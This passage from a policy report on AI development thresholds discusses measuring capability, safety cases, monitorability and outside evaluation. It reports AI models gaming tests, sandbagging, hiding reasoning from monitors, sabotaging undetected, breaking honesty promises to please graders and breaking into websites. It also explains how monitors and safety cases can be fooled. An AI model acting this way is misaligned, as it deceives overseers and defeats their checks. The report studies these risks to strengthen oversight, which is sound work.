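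Even an accurately reported figure can mislead. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.51. The other gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions and 0.4 on the tenth. It gets the tenth wrong, yet its average loss is only 0.10, because loss also falls when a model is more confident in its correct answers.

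Larsen and colleagues know about these problems but would still welcome a limit on loss. Pachocki himself listed several, including that the measure misses advances outside pretraining and does little to show which tests or precautions a developer needs. Larsen and colleagues answer that an incomplete limit can still slow progress, and that companies could extend it later. They would much prefer a limit that also restricted research on pretraining methods, so that unused discoveries did not pile up. Their argument depends on companies treating the limit as a first step.

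### Capability indexes

A capability index measures the finished model, so it includes what reinforcement learning adds. Epoch AI's index is based on item response theory, a method from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies a version of the method to mathematics questions. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

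where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A computer finds the values that best fit the results, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

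Putting benchmarks on a single scale lets researchers compare models that were given different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. When old benchmarks become too easy, harder ones can be added to the same scale. But a point on the scale has no fixed meaning, so a rise from 140 to 150 may add more or less danger than a rise from 150 to 160.

The choice of tests also affects the result. *Epoch AI*, an unofficial reference page about the group, says that Anthropic adapted the public index for its own use and added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* guesses that Anthropic's version has more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the high end. A common threshold would need one list of tests that no developer controls.

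A threshold based on test scores would also need rules for how the model takes the tests. Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures had sped up since 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. If Alder-4 scores 148 when it may write 10,000 words of reasoning and 156 when it may write a million, whether it crosses a threshold of 150 depends on which limit applies, so the rule must specify one. For safety, the limit should be the most reasoning that an attacker or the developer itself could plausibly pay for.

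Scores can also overstate what a model does in practice. METR's research updates page, *Notes*, reports that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's automatic tests. The acceleration Epoch AI found was concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. An index built from tests in these fields could rise quickly while the model improved much less at other tasks, such as persuading people.

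Developers usually game an index by training for the tests to score higher. Under a threshold, they would want a lower score and could get one by giving the model poor instructions or too little time. An outside tester with full access could prevent most of this. The index also gives little advance warning, which is harder to fix because nobody can score a model until it can take the tests, and by then thieves could steal it. A trend line through earlier models' scores offers some warning, but one drawn in early 2024 would have missed the jump that reasoning models brought.

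### Tests of specific dangerous abilities

A general score does not show whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, so developers' own frameworks mostly use direct tests. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a demanding test could work. Testers ask beginners to simulate the main steps of a biological attack. Only some of them have access to the model, and the difference between the two groups' success rates estimates how much the model helps.

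If 10% of beginners succeed at a dangerous task without the model and 35% succeed with it, the difference is 25 percentage points. That difference measures danger much more directly than a loss of 0.70 or an index score of 150. It also helps show which safeguards are needed, since a model that helps with biological weapons needs different safeguards from one that can break into computers.

These tests are slow and expensive, and their results can be hard to interpret. With 20 people in each group, chance alone could easily make a real difference of 25 points appear as 10 or 40. Anthropic's cheaper biology tests could not show whether the risk was low or high, and OpenAI restricted Astra because it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability. In 2025 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy warned that capability tests were not on track to do what people expected of them. Commitments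 to take precautions once a model reaches a certain ability depend on tests that can detect that ability.

A direct test also covers only the danger its designers thought of. Pachocki's case for a general measure is strongest here, because he expects new abilities that nobody is testing for. Loss or an index could at least show that a model was moving beyond the range of earlier models. Testers would then have a reason to look for unexpected abilities before the company put the model to work.

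### How much AI speeds up AI research

Kaplan says the purpose of pacing is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. A threshold could therefore directly measure how much AI speeds up research. If the speed-up is 2, a company makes as much progress in six months as it would have made in a year without AI. A high speed-up today also warns about later models, since it means better ones will arrive sooner.

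The speed-up is easy to confuse with the amount of work that AI does. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

S = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/k]

Suppose coding takes up half of the research time at Alder and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole project becomes about 1.8 times as fast, because Alder's staff still do the other half at the old pace. If AI could do 80% of the work ten times as fast, the project would be about 3.6 times as fast. The remaining human work limits the overall speed-up until AI takes over nearly all of it. The speed-up can then rise very fast, so a threshold of, say, 5 might leave little time to respond.

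Estimates of AI's effect on research at real companies are rough, because each depends on a guess about what the same company would have done that year without AI. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated, under standard economic assumptions, that individual researchers were probably more than twice as productive at that time. The published self-reports put the gain between twofold and fourfold, and the organisations behind them urge caution.

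METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even so, researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence, much of which had several plausible readings. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Other developers would probably do the same, because a convincing account of how AI speeds up research also shows competitors how to speed up theirs. Comparing two companies would be harder still, since one might speed up its coding and the other its choice of experiments.

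Measuring the model's research skills separately would avoid some of this secrecy. But another METR team, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that those skills were getting harder to measure as they improved. A company could also publish simpler figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders could track these figures over time, even if they never yield a reliable estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

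### Using several measures together

In addition to loss, Kaplan wants companies to track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. He has offered to share data with OpenAI and others. Measuring evasion is valuable because it bears directly on whether safeguards will work. If Alder-4 can hide flaws from the monitoring software, Alder needs better software whatever the model's loss or general score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor AI deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

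The measures also become available at different times, so they suit a regime with more than one gate. Before training, a developer has only planned compute and a forecast of loss, which are enough to decide who must notify a regulator and prepare for tests. During pretraining, the measured loss can show that the model is stronger than planned. The index and the tests of dangerous abilities can then inform the decision about internal use, and the speed-up of research can show whether the next model is likely to arrive sooner than expected.

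A regime that combines measures must also specify whether the requirements apply when a model crosses any of the thresholds or only when it crosses all of them. If the thresholds were a loss of 0.89 and an index score of 145, GPT-4.5 would cross only the first and o3 only the second. Both models would have to meet the requirements if crossing one threshold were enough, but neither would if a model had to cross both. Requiring both would also let a developer avoid the requirements by manipulating whichever measure is easier to manipulate. Applying the requirements when a model crosses any threshold is safer but produces more false alarms, as it would for GPT-4.5, which scored lower on Anthropic's index than o1.

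## What could show that a model is aligned well enough to continue

Once a model crosses a threshold, a standard could require its developer to prove any of three claims before going further: that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, that it has the ability but people would notice its misbehaviour in time to stop it, or that it has no tendency to misbehave, even when nobody is watching. Strictly speaking, only the third claim concerns alignment, but a developer could also use either of the first two to argue for continuing.

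| Claim | Evidence it needs | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model can't do serious harm | Skilled testers try hard to get dangerous work out of the model, and fail | Better models, and models that underperform on purpose |
| Detection: people would notice in time | Testers order the model to misbehave and count how often monitoring catches it | Models that reason without writing, or control what they write |
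| Tendency: the model doesn't try | Tests of unprompted behaviour, study of the model's internal workings, records of real use | Models that recognise tests |

Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the ability to check alignment methods is now arguably more important than the methods themselves. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, so developers have to find out by experiment.

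### When a model is no longer too weak

The simplest claim to rely on is that a model is unable to cause a given harm. A model that can't write working attack code won't break into a power grid, whatever it is inclined to do. But this claim holds for fewer dangers with each generation of models, and the tests that support it become less informative over time.

*Claude Opus 4.6* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines that model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that they could no longer rule out that it could replace an entry-level researcher, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Eleven thought the model was unlikely to become such a replacement even with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model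 was good enough already. Anthropic went back to those five, decided that they had misread the threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported a final count of zero out of 16.

Mowshowitz objected that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have answered no, even though that is too high to rule replacement out.

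A low score can also mean the model held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had another Claude model read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities, and researchers checked the suspicious ones. They found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6, but Anthropic conceded that the check could easily miss subtle, unstated sandbagging. By September, the claim that models are too weak to be dangerous had failed for hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reached the company's Critical level in that area, so any case for releasing it had to rest on other grounds.

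### What a clean test record proves

A behavioural test puts a model in a situation where it could misbehave and records what it does. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, gives Alder-4 3,000 independent tasks in which it could plant a flaw in the company's code, and it never does. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

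(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

A rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. Alder would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

The bound also holds only if the trials are independent. If the 3,000 tasks are small variations on 30 scenarios, Alder may have learned little more than it would from 30 trials, which would give a bound of about 10%.

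Most importantly, the model has to behave in use as it does in tests. If Alder-4 recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do elsewhere, only 300 trials are informative, and the bound rises to 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, Alder can't learn anything about real use from clean results, however many it collects.

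### Models that know they are being tested

Models' awareness of being tested is already a practical problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, states that AI systems typically know when they are being tested, can choose to behave better, and do so. METR was considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy but didn't know whether they were feasible.

The Opus 4.6 card shows why evaluation awareness is hard to measure. Opus 4.6 remarked less often than Opus 4.5 that it was being tested, but Anthropic's further analysis suggested that it could often tell a test from real use without saying so. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that had an early version of the model for three working days, also found that it brought up the subject less but was better at identifying tests when asked. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception,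 saw so much stated awareness of testing that it could not reach a formal assessment in the time it had.

OpenAI tracks a related behaviour called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised it to emphasise that its measurements cover only the metagaming that the model writes down. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings.

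Tests built from real work should be harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is good evidence of progress, and the sample is far larger than most. However, OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop may have come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect.

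### Good behaviour for the wrong reason

Even a model that isn't suspicious of a particular test may behave well only because good behaviour usually scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish this motive from a wish to do what the developer wants. The two motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader, the paper's term for the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewards what the developer intends.

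The team from Apollo and OpenAI therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They further trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They kept this information out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise it as a test. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

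The models came from different points in one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 attempts. A model that valued honesty for its own sake would keep its promise about equally often in both conditions. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would benefit it, which would have counted as a good result on an ordinary honesty test.

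Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also moved towards the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters of style as training continued, while its responses to other authorities changed little. In another experiment, the team compared an open-weight OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version trained to cheat for reward. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

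The study doesn't show that the released version of o3 behaved like this, because safety training came later and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably because they made honesty more prominent. Still, Højmark and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that more safety training would solve the problem. If the grader already rewards honest behaviour, a model that optimizes for the grader's approval earns full marks, so training has nothing to correct.

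A standard could use the same method. It could require Alder to measure how often Alder-4 is honest and to show that this rate changes little when the model's beliefs about its grader change. That would test why the model behaves as it does, though only on the kinds of task that the testers try.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to something meaningful, such as the model treating its situation as a test. They can train a small program called a probe to detect the pattern, and they can weaken the pattern to see how the model's behaviour changes.

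When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, the model misbehaved modestly more in some audits, particularly by cooperating with harmful instructions and misuse. Most other results barely changed. Ordinary tests may have made the model look slightly better than it was. Alternatively, considering whether it is being tested may help the model recognise malicious requests, so suppressing that thought would impair its judgement. The intervention also reduced the model's statements about being tested much more than its apparent awareness of being tested.

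That makes interpretability useful for checking other evidence, but it is not yet enough on its own to support a claim about a model's tendencies. A probe finds patterns that researchers have thought to look for, and nobody can list all the patterns that would lead to harm. Pachocki hopes to combine evidence from a model's activations and its written reasoning by training monitors with direct access to both.

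### Reading the model's reasoning

A monitor, usually another AI model, can check what a model does, such as the commands it runs, or the chain of thought it writes beforehand. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can work far better than watching actions and outputs alone.

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the way developers train reasoning models, rewarding the final result and leaving the reasoning ungraded, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan while it thinks. If developers punished bad plans in the reasoning, the model might learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper with contributors from several leading laboratories, recommended investing in the method but warned that it might be fragile.

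Developers have since accidentally broken the rule against grading models' reasoning. OpenAI found that it had graded some models' reasoning during training, and concluded after an investigation that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had also exposed its models' reasoning to grading.

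Pachocki gives three other reasons why the method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining lets them solve more problems without writing out any reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. Only six months later, the company reported that Astra controlled its reasoning better than Sol. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform without detection and sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw no sign of hidden codes in the reasoning, which suggests that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need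 little thought.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes using two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Lower pretraining loss and some changes in model design improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers acknowledge that both stand-ins are imperfect, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models grow more capable.

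Outside evidence supports this. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) draws on AISI's tests of frontier models before release. It reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected in May.

Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its final output. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't practice fooling one. The method improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded. Nobody knows yet whether it would work as well on a frontier model that no longer needs to write out its reasoning.

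### A safety case for one gate

None of these methods is enough alone, so a developer has to combine them in a safety case. Under the guidelines OpenAI published in September, a safety case would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of past incidents.

Alder's case for its gate on research use might read as follows.

*Conclusion: Alder can use Alder-4 for AI research for the next three months without an unacceptable risk of sabotage.*

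1. Alder-4 works only in an isolated system, so the main way it could do serious harm is by planting flaws in Alder's code or in the training of Alder-5.
2. Monitoring software reads every action and all the written reasoning. It caught 96 of 100 attempts at sabotage that its engineers had never seen.
3. Those attempts were at least as hard to catch as any that Alder-4 would make on its own. *(Weakest premise.)*
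4. Staff can stop a task within ten minutes of an alarm, and no change reaches Alder-5's training for at least a day.
5. Alder-4 rarely attempts sabotage. It made no attempt in 3,000 test tasks.
6. Alder will suspend use and repeat the tests if it catches a real attempt or trains the model further.

If Alder-4 does a million tasks, attempts sabotage in 0.1% of them and escapes detection in 4% of those attempts, 40 attempts succeed. The 4% comes from a sample of only 100, so the true escape rate could be as high as about 9%, in which case 90 would succeed. These are cautious upper figures, not forecasts, and the panel would still have to decide how much damage one successful attempt could do.

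Premise 3 is the weakest because testers told Alder-4 to attempt sabotage, and it may not have tried its best. A model that deliberately made clumsy attempts would produce the same 96 catches as a model that was easy to catch. Astra underperformed in OpenAI's tests without being detected, so this worry is not just theoretical. Premise 5 is also uncertain, but Alder would have some warning if it were false, because frequent attempts would set off frequent alarms. If premise 3 is false, the alarms may not go off either. Alder could strengthen premise 3 by having human experts write some of the attempts and by training a copy of the model specifically to evade the software.

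### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic has published a much longer argument of this kind. Its August 2026 risk report treats risk from misalignment as the probability that a problem occurs, multiplied by the harm it would do and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic considers known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear across many situations, and unknown misalignment limited to particular ones.

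Anthropic argues that current models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities because they do badly at reasoning without writing out their steps, at keeping things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were wrong, so a reader can't treat monitoring, testing and other safeguards as independent layers of protection.

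Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) went through the argument claim by claim. Mowshowitz thought the models probably lack covert capabilities for now, and agreed that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely. He found the case against misalignment in particular situations much weaker, because it rested mostly on Anthropic's experience so far. He also rejected the claim that the company's list of threats was complete. Ruling out the eight routes to catastrophe on that list is only weak evidence against routes the company didn't foresee.

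Anthropic argued in its report that its monitoring would probably reveal serious trouble. Mowshowitz replied that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a review prompted by problems at OpenAI. This doesn't refute the whole report, but it is some evidence against the claim that monitoring would catch serious trouble.

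Anthropic's separate claims supported a rating of very low risk, but it rated the overall risk as low to allow for the possibility that the argument itself was mistaken. Mowshowitz agreed that it should make this allowance.

Outside scrutiny of these documents is still limited. In 2025, METR reviewed an earlier pilot report on sabotage and broadly accepted its conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so. Mowshowitz could check the published reasoning but not the records behind it.

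### Whether monitorability can be the first standard

OpenAI wants the first shared threshold to depend on how well people can monitor a model. This is a good place to start because testers can instruct a model to misbehave and count how often a monitor catches it, without waiting for rare failures or proving anything about the model's motives. Monitoring also provides much of the evidence about how a model tends to behave, so a developer that can no longer monitor its model will find every later question about alignment harder to answer.

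It also fits OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathered evidence that models with lower pretraining loss consistently do more without written reasoning, and asked the leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. If the relationship holds generally, a limit on loss would restrain one cause of declining monitorability.

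OpenAI has said only that it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* pointed out that OpenAI did not define that limit. The choice of limit matters because a rule that each new model must be at least as monitorable as the last would have blocked Astra's release in September.

The score OpenAI uses in *Monitoring Monitorability* would be a poor pass mark by itself. It multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of harmless behaviour that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of misbehaviour and wrongly flags 10% of harmless behaviour scores 0.81. So does one that catches all misbehaviour and wrongly flags 19% of harmless behaviour, but it would raise 190,000 false alarms in a million harmless tasks, and staff would soon start ignoring them. A standard should set separate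 requirements for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate.

The standard also has to specify which model does the monitoring. OpenAI's study used GPT-5 Thinking at high effort. METR has found that detection depends on how strong the monitor is relative to the model it watches, so a developer that keeps the same monitor could pass this year and fail next year with a stronger model.

The sample size also matters. The rule for Alder required 95 catches in 100 attempts, but 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95% requires at most one miss in 100 attempts, or eight in 300, so Alder's 96 catches would not be enough.

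The attempts must also be real. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that monitorability only appeared to drop late in one training run. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the test was counting ordinary mistakes as sandbagging that the monitor had missed. OpenAI now withholds such results if fewer than 10% of the test problems produce the behaviour being tested.

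A usable pass mark for Alder might therefore look like this.

| What the standard must specify | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour covered | Sabotage of code, theft of the model, deliberate underperformance |
| Monitor | A named model that reads actions and reasoning |
| Catch rate | At least 95% for each kind of misbehaviour |
| False alarms | At most 1% of harmless tasks |
| Sample | 300 genuine, previously unseen attempts of each kind, with at most eight misses |
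| Effort | Testers train one copy of the model to avoid detection |
| Response | Staff can stop a task within ten minutes |
| Expiry | New tests after any further training |

The rule should accept any reliable means of detecting misbehaviour, including reading the model's activations. If it required the monitor to read a chain of thought, a developer could pass by training its model to write tidy reasoning, and the standard would mean little for models that think without writing. Pachocki's suggested milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, fits this approach.

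Even a demanding pass mark would show only whether misbehavior can be detected, not how likely the model is to misbehave. OpenAI accepts this limit in a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The company calls the model's underlying alignment the main protection against harm in wide public use and says there is "no substitute for this".

### Whether today's methods are enough for the next step

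Those who favour continuing can point out that tests have found real faults, which led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The released Astra did worst when testers told it to evade monitoring, and on most measures it broke rules less often than Sol. Developers also have safeguards that don't depend on a model's good intentions, such as isolating it or stopping its task. Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, because people will need capable, aligned AI to secure computer systems against unrestrained, unfriendly AI.

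Pachocki nevertheless concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The main reason for caution is that the methods can fail together. A model that recognises tests, reasons without writing its reasoning down and tends to do whatever its grader rewards could pass both the behavioural and the monitoring tests, and more clean results of the same kind would not reveal it. Each new generation seems to be better at recognising tests and at unwritten reasoning, and the o3 study suggests that more reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency to do what the grader rewards.

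The evidence is good enough for a model only somewhat more capable than the last, working in isolation for a limited period under monitoring that testers have seriously tried to defeat. It does not show that a model can be trusted without monitoring. Nor does it support a large jump in ability, because test results from the previous model would then be a poor guide to the new one. Anthropic describes Model 2, the most advanced of its models in the August report, which it keeps for internal use, as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The earlier jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which Mowshowitz put at several release cycles' worth of progress, would have needed much stronger evidence than anyone could have offered.

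## How compliance would be checked

In the invented Alder example, two evaluators read the company's records and found that engineers had tuned the monitoring software on 30 of the 100 test attempts. The panel would not otherwise have known. Any standard for building more capable AI needs evaluators with enough access to find out what the company has left out.

### What a checker has to establish

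A checker has to establish four facts, and each one requires different access.

| Fact | Access needed | How a developer could mislead the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Which models exist, including unreleased ones | Records of all large computing jobs, and a count of the company's chips | Leave a model off the list |
| Whether the company ran the tests properly | The model, the test settings, full transcripts and the training data | Train on the test, or test a weaker version |
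| Whether the safeguards operate | The live system, its alarm records and permission to attack it | Demonstrate a safeguard that covers only some teams |
| Whether development stopped when required | Computing logs and staff interviews throughout the pause | Continue the work under another name |

Inspectors can't rely on a company's own list to know which models exist. The public learned of OpenAI's research prototype only after it had taken part in the Hugging Face break-in. Computing use is better evidence, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks and leaves records in the software that assigns work to the chips.

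It is harder to show that development stopped, because the checker has to prove that something did not happen. Suppose Alder has 100,000 chips and must stop training for 90 days. Its logs account for 97% of the chips' time, and Alder blames faults and idle machines for the rest. If the chips are Nvidia H100s running at half their rated speed, the missing 3% could perform

3,000 chips × 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

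That is enough to train a model above the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The checker would need nearly complete accounts and would also want to ask the training staff what they had worked on for three months.

Somebody has to try to defeat a safeguard to find out whether it works. The evaluator METR reports two such attempts from 2026 in *Updates*, its list of publications. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which a review of the companies' written policies would probably have missed.

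### Internal audit and outside evaluators

Six kinds of people could do this work.

| Checker | Independence | Who pays | Access | Secrecy | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Low | The developer | Potentially complete | The developer decides what to publish | Only what management grants |
| Hired evaluator | Moderate | The developer or donors | Usually days or weeks, with chosen material | The developer can usually edit or redact | None |
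| Embedded evaluator | Moderate | The developer or donors | Close to an employee's | The developer can redact | None so far |
| Licensed auditor | Depends on who chooses the auditor | Usually the developer | Set by law | Set by law | Can report a failure to the government |
| Government examiner | High from the developer, lower from politicians | Taxpayers, or fees on developers | Whatever the law compels | Can handle classified material | Yes, if the law grants it |
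| Whistleblower | High after deciding to speak | Nobody | Whatever the job involves | Risks a lawsuit over confidential material | None |

Internal auditors know where to look and can start immediately, but they work for the people they criticise. At Anthropic, an Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews the company's reports on sabotage risk. When METR (2026) did its own review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it a draft of the team's review, five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Sharing an internal audit like this doesn't make the auditors independent, but it does make the audit more credible, because outsiders can see whether they asked their colleagues hard questions.

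Most outside evaluations have been brief. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, with ten business days of API access. METR took no payment and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then edit. The evaluation asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, or to judge the model's alignment.

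Evaluators who see several companies can also compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared non-public information and gave METR more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR relies on donations, though companies supply free access and computing credits. Because of the donations, it depends less on developers than a contractor paid by them would, but it still needs them to grant access.

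An outsider who holds several developers' secrets also becomes a target for thieves. METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy in a post on its confidentiality rules. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. Thieves had stolen a key for using public models in March, and in May attackers had probed METR's systems and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR found no sign that the attackers had obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. A law that required several evaluators at every developer would also have to set security standards for the evaluators.

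### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's September commitment to embedded evaluators was supposed to overcome the limits of short visits. The evaluators would assess models and training, verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise about pacing verifiable.

On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six team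 members had company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic could still require them to redact some sensitive findings. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is also an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company looks for evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, hold no shares in the company they assess, and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits the last condition poorly. Since 2025 it has been Anthropic's commercial partner in helping large companies use Claude, so a damning assessment could hurt its own business. METR has no such conflict, but six people are a small team to assess a company with thousands of employees.

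*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published four days after Amodei's essay, argued that METR was not, because it had too few staff and too many personal connections to the industry, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges thought a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

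The point about authority is right. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors work for public agencies, and a bank cannot send them away. Even bank supervisors sometimes fail to act on what they find. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in 2023. The staffing complaint may weaken, since METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The best test of the concern about social ties is whether METR publishes conclusions that Anthropic would rather not hear.

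Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should fund them. In November Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. Such a law could settle all three questions and stop a company from withdrawing evaluators' access after unfavorable findings.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work ran from 12 August, a month before Amodei's commitment, to 29 October. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use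 of its models, mostly for analysing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

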